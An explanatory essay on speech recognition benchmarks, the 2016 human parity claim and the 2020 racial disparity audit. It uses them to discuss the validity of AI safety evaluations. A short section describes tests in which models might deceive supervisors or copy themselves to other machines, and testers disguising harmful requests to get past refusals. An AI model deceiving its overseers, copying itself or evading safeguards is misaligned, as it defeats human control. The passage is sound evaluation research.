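# Speech recognition benchmarks, real speakers and the validity of AI safety evaluations

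## How speech recognisers and AI models are tested

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into text. In 2016, researchers at Microsoft reported that their system transcribed a standard set of telephone conversations about as accurately as professional transcribers. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) ran five commercial recognisers on interviews with 115 Americans and found an average word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Both results can be correct because each describes only the speech the researchers tested. It is unclear how far either result supports a conclusion about a new speaker.

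The same puzzle arises for safety evaluations, which test whether an AI model could cause serious harm, tends to misbehave, or has safeguards that work. Speech recognition is a useful field for studying this puzzle because it has decades of benchmarks and, more recently, a series of audits that tested the same kind of software on other speakers. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems.

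### Word error rate

Speech researchers score a machine's transcript against one that a person has made by hand. A program lines up the two texts and finds the smallest number of word edits that would turn one into the other. An edit can be a substitution (a wrong word in place of the right one), a deletion (a missing word) or an insertion (an extra word). The word error rate (WER) is then

WER = (S + D + I) / N

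where S, D and I count the three kinds of edit and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. Lower is better.

The phrase "and my mother was a" appears in the interviews Koenecke and colleagues studied. If a recogniser transcribed it as "in my mother was", it would have substituted "in" for "and" and deleted "a". That is two errors in five words, a WER of 0.4, or 40%. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives a real example with a much higher WER. In one part of the utterance, a caller said "i left the portable phone upstairs last night", which the recogniser transcribed as "i love to portable form of stores last night". Over the whole thirteen-word utterance, it made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, for a WER of 76.9%.

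The word error rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors, but the total is divided only by the number of words spoken. A recogniser that turns the single word "no" into "no I know" has inserted two words, so its error rate is 200%.

Before counting errors, researchers normalise both transcripts, rewriting them by common rules so that spelling differences do not count as errors. Without this step, a correct transcription would be counted as wrong if the machine printed "$100" where the human transcriber typed "one hundred dollars". The usual rules, as Jurafsky and Martin list them, remove the transcriber's comments, remove or standardise "uh" and "um", treat "I'm" and "I am" alike, and unify British and American spelling. Normalising takes judgement, especially when the speaker's pronunciation departs from the usual spelling. Koenecke and colleagues changed "aks" to "ask"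 in the human transcripts because none of the recognisers uses the spelling "aks". Otherwise, every correct "ask" from a machine would have counted as a mistake. They also deleted filler words and expletives, which the five recognisers handled in different ways.

WER gives every word the same weight. A transcript that loses "Tuesday" scores the same as one that loses "of", though only the first is likely to make somebody miss an appointment. Jurafsky and Martin write that researchers broadly agree a weighted measure would be better, but have found it hard to agree on one that works for every application. This is partly why WER is still used.

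### What the standard tests contain

Researchers often test speech recognisers on three collections of recordings. Switchboard dates from the early 1990s and holds 2,430 telephone conversations between strangers, about six minutes each, with prompts to get them talking. CallHome, from later that decade, holds 120 unscripted half-hour calls between native speakers of English, mostly close friends or relatives. LibriSpeech holds more than 1,000 hours of volunteers reading out-of-copyright books aloud. The table gives the rough error rates that Jurafsky and Martin report for good systems around 2023 and 2024, with two harder collections for comparison.

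| Test set | Speech it contains | Rough WER |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech "clean" | Audiobooks, easier speakers | 1.4% |
| LibriSpeech "other" | Audiobooks, harder speakers | 2.6% |
| Switchboard | Strangers on the telephone | 5.8% |
| CallHome | Friends and family on the telephone | 11% |
| CORAAL | Interviews with African American speakers | 16.2% |
| CHiME-6 | Dinner parties, distant microphones | 25.5% |

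Machines can easily transcribe speech that is read aloud, because people slow down and speak clearly when they read, much as they do when they talk to a machine. Conversation between people who know each other is much harder to transcribe.

To divide LibriSpeech, its compilers ran an existing recogniser over all the recordings, ranked the speakers by error rate, and put roughly the half with lower error rates into "clean". The speakers in that half have accents closer to US English, and their recordings are of higher quality. A low error rate on "clean" is therefore partly due to the selection of speakers whom an older recogniser already transcribed well.

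The table does not isolate the effect of who is speaking. The CORAAL interviews differ from Switchboard calls in equipment, topic and style as well as dialect, so researchers cannot attribute the whole difference between 5.8% and 16.2% to any one of these. Separating their effects requires recordings that match as closely as possible in everything except the factor being studied.

### Accent and dialect

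An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, while a dialect also has its own grammar and vocabulary. Everybody speaks at least one dialect. Mainstream US English (MUSE), the prestige variety that dominates American speech benchmarks, is also a dialect.

So is African American English (AAE), which some papers call African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Many Black Americans speak it, to varying degrees, and it has rules. One person in the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues used said "he a pastor", where a MUSE speaker would say "he's a pastor". The linguist William Labov showed in the 1960s that AAE speakers can leave out "is" where MUSE speakers can shorten it to "'s", but keep it where it can't be shortened, as at the end of "that's what he is". Another speaker, from Princeville, North Carolina, said of a company that "it done changed name". Here "done" marks a completed action,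 and "name" lacks the plural "-s". In the same sentence, the speaker also followed regular pronunciation patterns, dropping the final consonant of "at", starting "that" with a sound close to "d", and using a vowel in place of the "r" in "enterprise".

Because the patterns are regular, software can learn them from enough recordings. Jurafsky and Martin warn that regional dialects, ethnic dialects and children's speech can be quite difficult for a recogniser trained only on speakers of standard dialects. Auditors therefore report results by speaker group, meaning people who share a dialect, accent, age band, speech condition or social category. Groups of different kinds overlap only partly. For example, some of the Black speakers whose interviews Koenecke and colleagues studied used very few features of AAE.

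### From a score to a decision

People who design school and aptitude tests have debated for decades what conclusions a score supports, and their answer applies well to speech recognisers and AI models. In his 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity applies to how people interpret scores and act on them, not to the test itself. He held that whether an interpretation holds across groups and settings must be tested with evidence, and that the question stays open as those groups and settings change.

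Michael Kane, another theorist of educational measurement, turned this into a procedure by treating the reasoning from a test performance to a conclusion as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own support. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts his approach to machine learning and divides some of the inferences more finely. Four are enough here: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

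Scoring turns a response into a number. For a recogniser, the response is a transcript and the number is its WER. This step is sound if the human transcript is accurate and the normalisation rules are fair. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on Kane's method, names the choice and training of raters as evidence for this step, and in speech work the raters are the transcribers. A score also covers only what the benchmark checks. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that writes a script. If the benchmark checks that the script runs but not the state in which it leaves the computer, a high score is no evidence about that state.

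Generalisation is the inference from the score to other items like those in the test. If f is the model, x an input, y the right answer and ℓ the rule that measures the error, then the average error on n test items, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), estimates the model's average error over an endless supply of similar items. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together make the estimate trustworthy. The test items must be independent of the model, which rules out, for instance, items that developers trained it on; they must be independent draws from a single population; and there must be enough of them. A large sample of Switchboard calls easily meets the last condition, but it represents only the population of Switchboard calls.

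Extrapolation is the further step to real use, where speakers, microphones and purposes differ. Statistics alone cannot justify this step, and evidence from image recognition shows how much accuracy can be lost. Researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a famous benchmark of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models that Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept their ranking. A buyer who wants to know which of two recognisers is better might take some comfort from that, but a court deciding whether a machine's transcripts are accurate enough for testimony needs to know how accurate they are, not just how the machine ranks.

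The last step is deciding whether to buy, deploy or forbid a recogniser or model. A true statement about its performance does not settle that decision. Freiesleben and Zezulka add conditions about what the decision-maker values, whether the decision rule is fair across subgroups, and whether it harms the wider system.

External validity, the degree to which a result holds for people, inputs and conditions outside the test, belongs mainly to extrapolation. Judging it requires knowing the target population, which is the people, inputs and conditions the result is meant to apply to. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers to state their target population explicitly, including whether the users are novices or experts and which version of the AI system they had. For example, "English speakers" is a much larger target population than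 "strangers who agreed to talk on the telephone in the early 1990s".

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. It matters at scoring, when someone chooses what to count, and again whenever someone gives the resulting number a name such as "speech recognition ability". In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) distinguish the construct, which nobody can observe directly, from its operationalisation, the measurable thing that stands in for it. In their clearest example, American health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for extra care, but used software that predicted each patient's future costs. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with the same needs, partly because they had less access to care, and only 18% of the patients whom one such model selected were Black. The software could predict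 costs well and still fail to identify the patients with the greatest need, and this failure harmed Black patients. Jacobs and Wallach insist that construct validity is a matter of degree and that people must establish it by argument rather than treat it as a simple yes-or-no check.

Messick describes two ways a test can fail to measure its construct. It may be too narrow and leave out part of the property, as a test of "conversational English" does if it contains hardly any AAE. Or something irrelevant may raise or lower scores, as when a history exam is written in such difficult prose that weak readers who know the history lose marks. Narrowness is hard to detect from a test's own results, because several descriptions of what it measures fit them. Reynolds (2026) makes this point about legal benchmarks in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. A good score fits "general legal reasoning"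 and "answering questions about a text supplied with the question" equally well. The two descriptions imply different results only on cases outside the test, so adding more items of the same kind will not show which is correct.

Kane's maxim was that a chain of reasoning is "only as strong as its weakest link". Reynolds adds that the links may each be sound and still not connect. One study might measure how well a model answers questions, while another measures how many errors remain after lawyers have reviewed a different product's drafts. Both can be right without the first supporting the second. Assuming a connection without checking it can lead to serious mistakes. For example, sellers of legal research tools claimed that the way they had built the tools made them free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations), but researchers who tested the tools found hallucinations on more than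 17% of queries.

Some claims need more of the chain than others. An existence claim is that a system can do something at least once or under some conditions. A population claim is about how often it succeeds or fails across a stated target population. "This recogniser can garble a plain sentence about a telephone" is an existence claim, and the CallHome caller's case is enough to prove it. "This recogniser gets a third of the words wrong for Black Americans" is a population claim, and striking examples can't prove it without a sample that represents Black Americans. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI models. If an evaluator sees a model do something, the model can do it under those conditions, even if it behaves differently outside the test. But an estimate of how often it does so in ordinary use could be wrong because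 of that difference.

The asymmetry runs the other way for absence. One success proves that a system can; a hundred failures do not prove that it cannot.

### Three kinds of safety evaluation

Evaluators of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, test for three broad things.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test what a model can do. An evaluator might put a model in a sealed computer network and see whether it can copy its own files to another machine and start running there. Some capability tests also involve human subjects. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model and compare what the two groups achieve. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* records several uses of the word "uplift", so two reports of it may measure different constructs. The research organisation RAND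 applies the word to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI institute has reserved it for help that a malicious user might get with real-world harm. OpenAI has occasionally used it for the improvement of one model version over another.

Propensity evaluations test a model's tendency to misbehave when it has the choice. Researchers might, for example, give a model office work and access to a company's email, plant a message that puts honesty in conflict with its assigned goal, and record how often it deceives its supervisor. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) distinguish capability from propensity because a model may be able to do harm but never do it, though they concede that the two are sometimes hard to separate in practice. In tests of deception, a model that lies badly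 and one that seldom lies may produce similar records.

Safeguard evaluations test the protections around a model. The simplest version gives the model a list of harmful requests, such as requests for instructions for making a poison, and counts how many it refuses. In a tougher version, testers disguise the requests until one gets through. The count supports an estimate of the refusal rate, at least for requests like those on the list. One successful disguised request is enough to show that the safeguard can be bypassed.

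Capability tests in particular depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's best performance. Evaluators may rewrite the prompt, supply tools, or allow many attempts and count the task as solved if any one succeeds. These choices matter because a general-purpose model can fail a task under one prompt and complete it under another. Speech benchmarks need little elicitation, since a recogniser converts audio to text and its developers have every reason to submit their best version. When an evaluator reports that a model could not do something, the result holds only for the prompts, tools and attempts used in the test. A reader who does not know what those were cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the evaluator made too little effort to elicit it.

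Uuk and colleagues list poor elicitation among the threats to external validity, along with unrepresentative tasks and unrealistic settings. They rated 19 studies of properties that could contribute to humans losing control of AI, including deception and self-copying, and judged that none had high external validity. The studies cover models available up to mid-2025, which are now well out of date, so this judgement applies more to the methods than to current systems. Better methods may not solve the whole problem, because the researchers think a realistic test of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly. It would be irresponsible, for example, to release a model on the open internet to find out whether it can spread.

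## What the 2016 claim of human parity showed

Judging whether a machine transcribes as well as a person requires a measured human error rate. For years, speech researchers quoted a human word error rate (WER) of 4% on telephone conversations, but the figure came from a "personal communication" with no published data. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) measured the rate and reported that Microsoft's recogniser had reached human parity, meaning that it made no more errors than professional transcribers did on the same recordings.

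### Microsoft's measurement

Microsoft already sent recordings to a large commercial vendor for transcription every week. One transcriber typed out the audio from scratch, then a second listened to it and corrected the text. One week, the researchers added a public test set to the work list without comment. They wanted to measure the error rate of professionals "going about their normal everyday business".

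The test set came from an evaluation that the US standards institute, NIST, ran in 2000. It has a Switchboard portion and a CallHome portion, each with only 40 speakers and about 21,500 words.

The transcribers had a WER of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. In the version of the study that Microsoft revised in February 2017, the machine scored 5.8% and 11.0%. The difference on Switchboard was about 20 words out of 21,400. Two members of the team, Stolcke and Droppo, later ran the usual significance tests and found no significant difference between the machine and the transcribers (*Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, 2017). "Parity" is therefore a fair word for the result, but people soon described it more strongly. A blog post that shared the paper's title, *Achieving human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016), presented a system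 that "exceeds human performance" as the headline story.

Microsoft's system got more help than the human transcribers did. It combined the output of many neural networks, which the researchers selected and weighted using a separate set of calls. No single network had a WER below 6.4% on Switchboard or 12.2% on CallHome, so each would have done worse than the transcribers on its own. The transcribers had no special instructions and a large batch of other work to finish. However, the researchers adjusted the normalisation rules in the transcribers' favour, using trial and error to remove differences of convention between the human transcripts and the answer key. Stolcke and Droppo concede that this was effectively "cheating" on the transcribers' behalf.

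The transcribers and the machine worked from the same short segments, each from one side of a call. Separating the speakers made the job easier, but it also removed context that people normally rely on, such as the other person's last remark, which can help a transcriber work out a mumbled reply. The machine lost nothing by this, because its language model carried no information from one utterance to the next.

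The machine's mistakes were similar to the transcribers' in kind as well as number. Both mostly dropped or confused short words such as "I", "and" and "it". The main exception was that the machine wrote "uh-huh" where the speaker had said "uh" 45 times on CallHome, while the transcribers did so five times. "Uh-huh" tells the other person to carry on, and "uh" means roughly the opposite. At a conference in 2017, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors pairs of faulty transcripts beside the correct text and asked which one a person had made. The visitors chose correctly in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which was not significantly better than guessing. They judged from the text alone because the audio playback wasn't working.

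### IBM's slower transcribers

Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM thought a 5.9% error rate looked high for professional transcribers. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), they had Appen, a firm that knew about the experiment, transcribe the same test set again. Three transcribers, chosen for the quality of their past work, studied the conventions behind the answer key and worked independently. They spent an estimated 12 to 14 hours on each hour of audio and played it three or four times. A senior transcriber then checked all three versions.

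| Transcriber or system | Switchboard WER | CallHome WER |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's vendor | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's transcriber 1, unchecked / checked | 6.1% / 5.6% | 8.7% / 7.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 2, unchecked / checked | 5.3% / 5.1% | 6.9% / 6.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 3, unchecked / checked | 5.7% / 5.2% | 8.0% / 7.6% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

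On Switchboard, whether the machine wins depends on which transcriber it is compared with. IBM's own system still beat transcriber 1 after the human transcripts were checked, but it lost to the other two. On CallHome, all three transcribers comfortably beat both machines, even before their work was checked.

Saon and colleagues took the error rates of the best transcriber's checked transcripts, 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, as human performance. They concluded that parity was within reach on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome. Choosing the best of three people after seeing their scores slightly overstates human accuracy. Averaging the three checked transcripts gives 5.3% on Switchboard and 7.4% on CallHome, which narrows the gap between humans and the system without changing the conclusion.

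Much of the gap between Microsoft's transcribers and IBM's best transcriber on CallHome comes from words that Microsoft's transcribers left out. They omitted "I" 73 times, against 20 for IBM's transcriber, and "and" 59 times against 18. Omissions of these two words and of "it", "is" and "the" account for about 190 of the roughly 970 errors that separate the two transcripts. Xiong and colleagues had suggested that professionals under pressure to produce may skip what they aren't sure of. Stolcke and Droppo's explanation was that IBM's transcribers could get used to a speaker and work out unfamiliar words because they had access to the whole conversation. IBM's experiment changed both the transcribers' effort and their context, so it can't show how much each contributed.

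More effort would probably have lowered the human error rate further. Stolcke and Droppo point out that IBM could have hired more transcribers or let them confer, and ask where to draw the line. But at some point the remaining errors are no longer clear errors. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites research in which 95% of the discrepancies between very careful transcribers were "judgment calls" about contractions, hesitations, and rapid or difficult speech. Transcribers can also hear a name perfectly and still be marked wrong because, unlike the people on the call, they don't know how to spell it. A name that the CallHome answer key spells "Bentsy" appeared as "Bensi" seven times in Microsoft's human transcripts and as "Benji" ten times in IBM's best one.

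Instructions alone can greatly change how often human transcribers disagree. On data from a 2003 evaluation, transcribers working very carefully disagreed with one another on 4.1% to 4.5% of words, while those doing "quick transcription" disagreed on 9.6%. IBM's system had a WER of 8.0% on that year's test set. Disagreement between people isn't quite the same measure as error against an answer key, but the comparison suggests that the system was more accurate than hurried transcribers and much less accurate than careful ones.

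In AI evaluators' terms, IBM elicited near the best human performance, while Microsoft sampled ordinary performance. Either can be the right baseline. A company considering replacing a bulk transcription service should compare the machine with that service, as Microsoft did. A court that would otherwise pay for a careful transcript should use a baseline closer to IBM's.

### Speakers the machine had heard before

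Saon and colleagues at IBM also criticised the test because 36 of its 40 Switchboard speakers appear in the standard training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations. A recogniser may transcribe a person more accurately if it has trained on their voice, so they thought Switchboard scores were deceptively good. They preferred to judge their own system by its average error rate over six test sets, which was about 8%.

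IBM's training data contained 1,960 hours of calls collected much as Switchboard was, but only 15 hours from CallHome, where people called friends and relatives. Some of the system's errors on CallHome could therefore come from having little casual speech in its training data, whoever the speakers were.

Stolcke and Droppo replied by separating the four Switchboard speakers whose voices were not in the training data for Microsoft's system. The system did worse on them, with an average WER of 7.5% against 5.9% for the other 36. But the human transcribers also did worse on the same four people, at 7.7% against 6.0%. The transcribers had not trained on any of these voices, so Stolcke and Droppo concluded that the four were harder to understand.

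The argument is a good one, but it rests on very little data. The benefit of having heard a speaker before can be estimated as the machine's extra error on new speakers minus the humans' extra error on the same speakers:

(7.5 − 5.9) − (7.7 − 6.0) = −0.1 percentage points

This is close to zero, as Stolcke and Droppo's explanation predicts. The uncertainty around it is much larger. Across Switchboard speakers, error rates had a standard deviation of 2.8 points for the machine and 3.4 for the transcribers, with a correlation of 0.65. The gap between machine and human on a single speaker therefore has a standard deviation of about

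√(2.8² + 3.4² − 2 × 0.65 × 2.8 × 3.4) ≈ 2.6 points

With four speakers in one group and 36 in the other, the standard error of the estimate is 2.6 × √(1/4 + 1/36), or about 1.4 points. A rough 95% interval extends almost three points on either side of zero.

Results from four speakers make it unlikely that the machine's error rate doubles on a new voice, but they don't rule out an increase of two points, which would turn a tie on Switchboard into a clear loss. Stolcke and Droppo's statement that the overlap "seems to have no major effect" is reasonable only if "major" means more than two points. Microsoft could have learned much more by retraining the system without the 36 speakers and repeating the test.

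In *English Broadcast News Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2019), IBM's researchers again tested people and machines on the same recordings, this time of news broadcasts, and again found a significant gap in the humans' favour.

### Speech that is hard for everyone

Stolcke and Droppo's reasoning also helps when comparing groups. When a recogniser does worse for one group, as Koenecke and colleagues found for Black Americans, there are at least two possible reasons. The recordings may be harder for any listener, perhaps because the line is bad or people are mumbling, or the recogniser may have been trained on too little speech from people who talk that way. If human listeners show the same gap, that seems to favour the first explanation. Microsoft's data does show shared difficulty, as the speakers who were harder for the machine tended to be harder for the transcribers too, with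 a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome.

Microsoft's transcribers had no special practice with the 36 Switchboard speakers, so they were a useful control for the effect of such practice. But they had spent their lives hearing some accents more than others. If people and a machine have both heard mostly one dialect, both may make more errors on another, and the matching gaps in accuracy will look like a property of the speech itself.

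Recent work on Dutch shows how much comparisons between recognisers and people depend on the choice of listener. In *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021), an older Dutch recogniser had a WER of 52.1% on children from Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, when they read aloud, and between 33% and 38% on children from the Netherlands, depending on the region. *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech*, by Huisman, Popa and colleagues (2026), compared current recognisers with native listeners on the speech of Dutch children, older Dutch adults and Flemish speakers. The recognisers did about as well as the people and in some cases better. The researchers call the comparison preliminary and found that the choice of test recordings influenced the conclusions.

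In a bachelor's thesis from the same laboratory, *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech*, Huisman (2026) asked 20 adults to type out 40 sentences that children aged 7 to 11 had spoken to a machine. The listeners had a WER of 17.6%, compared with 12.8% for Google's telephone-speech recogniser and 18.5% for a research system trained on Dutch. Neither machine differed significantly from the listeners. With so few sentences, though, the test could easily miss a real difference of several points, and a single child can strongly affect the results. The two sentences that people found hardest came from the same nine-year-old. In one of them, the child said that his or her birthday wasn't until 18 October, and the listeners' average WER was 81%.

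The listeners heard each sentence only once. In a pilot, one person had a WER of 20.4% after a single hearing, then 13.7% on repeating the test with up to three hearings per sentence. Some of the improvement may have come from having just done the same test, but it brought the listener close to Google's score. Huisman allowed only one hearing because people can't replay speech in conversation. That makes sense for judging a voice assistant, but professional transcribers can replay a recording, so the study is not evidence that recognisers match them on child speech.

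Half of Huisman's listeners were parents or carers, and they transcribed children's speech no better than the rest, with a WER of 18.0% against 17.2%. An adult unfamiliar with children's speech may therefore be an adequate baseline, at least for school-age children the listeners have never met.

I would be slower to accept that for Flemish.

 

In *How good are humans at recognizing Flemish speech*, Popa let Dutch listeners hear each clip twice, and the recognisers still made fewer errors. Listeners who grew up in Flanders might well have done better than both. The people who speak a dialect are the obvious baseline for it, since they show how much an experienced listener can recover from the recording.

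Disordered speech gives the clearest evidence that familiarity matters. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) concerns a Czech speaker with dysarthria, a disorder that affects control of the muscles used in speech. Eight strangers tried to transcribe 25 recordings of one to three words each. Their error rate, counted in letters rather than words, was 118%, so they understood almost nothing. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%, and the best scored 42%. Testing only strangers would have led to the conclusion that nobody could understand this person from sound alone.

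Recognisers can improve on speech that people also struggle to understand. Zhang, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech*, tested listeners and three off-the-shelf recognisers on one Dutch speaker with severe dysarthria. All had average WERs above 70%. After the researchers trained models further on that speaker's own recordings, the models outperformed the human listeners, though their WERs stayed above 23%. The recordings therefore contained more usable information than the listeners or the original recognisers had extracted. If people also understand a group's speech less well, that doesn't excuse a recogniser's poor performance for that group.

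### The claim the result supports

Microsoft's researchers narrowed their wording when the study appeared in a journal. The new title was *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, and the abstract described the baseline as "a human error rate" for "commercial bulk transcription". It also made parity conditional on "sufficient matched training data". These changes address much of IBM's criticism. They are also consistent with the complaint by Beaver, a columnist for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's magazine, that parity does not appear to hold in real applications, especially for non-native speakers. Microsoft's test offers no separate result for such speakers.

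The result shows that a machine can match a commercial transcription service on a difficult public test. It supports only a narrow claim about a wider population of speakers. On telephone calls like those of the 40 Switchboard and 40 CallHome speakers, a combination of neural networks made about as many word errors as one vendor's transcribers doing routine work, when both were given the same isolated segments. The networks had been trained on about 2,000 hours of mostly similar calls. For Switchboard, the claim holds mainly for speakers whose voices were already in the training data.

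## The 2020 audit of error rates for Black and white speakers

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. All five had error rates nearly twice as high for the Black speakers. A single average, such as Microsoft's score over 40 telephone speakers on Switchboard, cannot show whether a recogniser works equally well for everyone.

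The cause of that gap is harder to establish than its size because there may be confounders, which are factors other than the one under study that differ between the groups and affect the outcome. For example, if interviewers used worse microphones for one group, that group's error rate would rise even if the recogniser handled both accents equally well.

### The recordings and the error rates

The Black speakers' interviews come from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL). Linguists interviewed 21 of the speakers in Princeville, a rural and almost entirely African American community in North Carolina, 39 in Washington, DC, and 13 in Rochester, New York. The white speakers' interviews come from Voices of California, a separate project that recorded 17 speakers in Sacramento and 25 in rural Humboldt County.

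Koenecke and colleagues cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee speaks. Age and gender also affect error rates, so they matched the snippets from Black and white speakers on age, gender and snippet length. They estimated from these traits how likely each snippet was to come from a Black speaker, then paired snippets from the two groups that had almost the same estimate. This left 2,141 snippets per group, with 19.8 hours of speech in total.

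The average WER was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, but the products varied widely. Microsoft's recogniser did best, at 0.27 and 0.15, and Apple's did worst, at 0.45 and 0.23. Even the best system had a higher error rate for Black speakers than the worst system had for white speakers. Black men had the highest error rate, 0.41, compared with 0.30 for Black women, 0.21 for white men and 0.17 for white women. Transcripts were also useless more often than the averages suggest, with a WER above 0.5 for 23% of Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of white speakers'.

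Even for the white Californians, Microsoft's product had a much higher error rate than the 5.8% that the company's research system had scored on Switchboard. The comparison is loose, because the product and the research system were different software and Switchboard contains telephone calls rather than interviews. Still, a customer of either race who expected the published error rate would have seen a higher one.

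These numbers come from recognisers that the companies have long since updated, but *Connecting the Dots* (2026) finds that recognisers still do worse on minority varieties of English than on the standard one.

### Words, grammar and sound

Recognisers of the time generally had two parts. An acoustic model, trained on audio, identified which words the sounds could be, and a language model, trained on text, estimated which sequence of words was likely. Koenecke and colleagues tried to find out which part caused the gap.

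The researchers first checked vocabulary, since a recogniser cannot transcribe a word outside its vocabulary. The companies don't publish their word lists, so the researchers collected every word that each recogniser had printed for any speaker. These lists covered 98% to 99% of the words that each group spoke. For Google, the figures were 98.7% for Black speakers and 98.6% for white speakers, so missing words cannot explain the gap.

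Next came the language model. The standard measure here is perplexity, which is roughly the number of words that the model treats as reasonable continuations at each point. For a sequence of N words x₁ to x_N, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/(N−1)) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where the sum runs from the second word to the last and P is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1 in 50 would have a perplexity of 50. Lower is better.

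The companies' language models were also secret, so the researchers used three public ones as stand-ins. All three predicted the Black speakers' words better than the white speakers' words. GPT-2, for example, had an average perplexity of 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers. But it was much worse at predicting some phrases in African American English (AAE) than their standard English equivalents. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor", and "where they from" had 570, compared with 20 for "where are they from".

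These results are compatible because the averages also depend on vocabulary. The Black speakers used 5,651 different words and the white speakers 6,280, and a smaller vocabulary is easier to predict. The low average therefore shows only that any difficulty AAE grammar caused the language models was too small to make the Black speakers' words harder to predict overall, not that the models handled the grammar well.

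A rough calculation supports this. A linguist marked AAE features in 150 of the Black speakers' snippets and found an average of 3.5 pronunciation features and 0.5 grammatical features per 47 words, or about one grammatical feature per 94 words. Even if each grammatical feature caused two errors, grammar would add only about two percentage points to the WER, compared with a gap of 16 points.

Grammar can still matter for particular constructions. In *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Martin and Tang (2020) examined how two recognisers handled the habitual "be" in more than 100 hours of AAE. In "they be working", for example, "be" means the action happens regularly. A recogniser that drops or changes it loses part of the meaning, even though the error adds little to the WER.

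To separate how speakers sounded from the words they used, Koenecke and colleagues found 206 pairs of identically worded phrases, each five to eight words long. In each pair, one phrase came from a Black speaker and the other from a white speaker of the same gender and similar age.

| Recogniser | WER on identical phrases, Black speakers | WER on identical phrases, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.28 | 0.12 |
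| IBM | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Amazon | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Google | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Microsoft | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Averaged over the five systems, the error rates are about 0.19 for Black speakers and 0.10 for white speakers. The ratio is as large as in the full set of snippets, which is what the researchers mean by an "equally large" gap. The gap in percentage points is smaller, at about 10 rather than 16, because the systems made fewer errors for both groups on these short phrases of common words.

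The researchers concluded that the way Black speakers sounded caused the acoustic models to make errors, probably because the models were trained on too little audio from Black speakers. The matched phrases are good evidence that the gap doesn't depend on word choice. But an acoustic model also receives the sound of the room and the microphone, and matching the words doesn't remove those differences.

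### Dialect density and Rochester

If AAE itself caused recognition errors, error rates should have been higher for people who used more of it. The researchers tested this with dialect density, the number of AAE features in a snippet divided by the number of words. The Princeville sentence about a company that "done changed name" has five features in 13 words, so its density is 0.38. Two other linguists each coded ten of the same snippets, and their scores correlated with the original ones at 0.92 and 0.74.

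| Interview site | Speakers | Average dialect density | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 21 Black | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 0.088 | 0.31 |
| Rochester | 13 Black | 0.047 | 0.20 |
| Sacramento | 17 white | not measured | 0.18 |
| Humboldt County | 25 white | not measured | 0.15 |

Error rates rose with the density of AAE features. The speakers in Rochester were Black but used few of these features, and the recognisers did almost as well on them as on the white speakers in Sacramento. This suggests that the recognisers had difficulty mainly with a way of speaking that is more common among Black Americans, rather than with all Black speakers. The difference between Black men and women fits the same pattern. Men's snippets had a higher average density than women's (0.13 compared with 0.096) and a higher error rate.

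Thirteen people are too few to represent Black residents of Rochester, let alone of the northern United States, and Koenecke and colleagues say that the differences between sites may be specific to their sample. Princeville, which had both the highest density and the highest error rate, is also hard to compare with the other four sites, because its interviews were recorded on cassette tape in 2004 and theirs on digital recorders between 2014 and 2017.

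### The provenance critique

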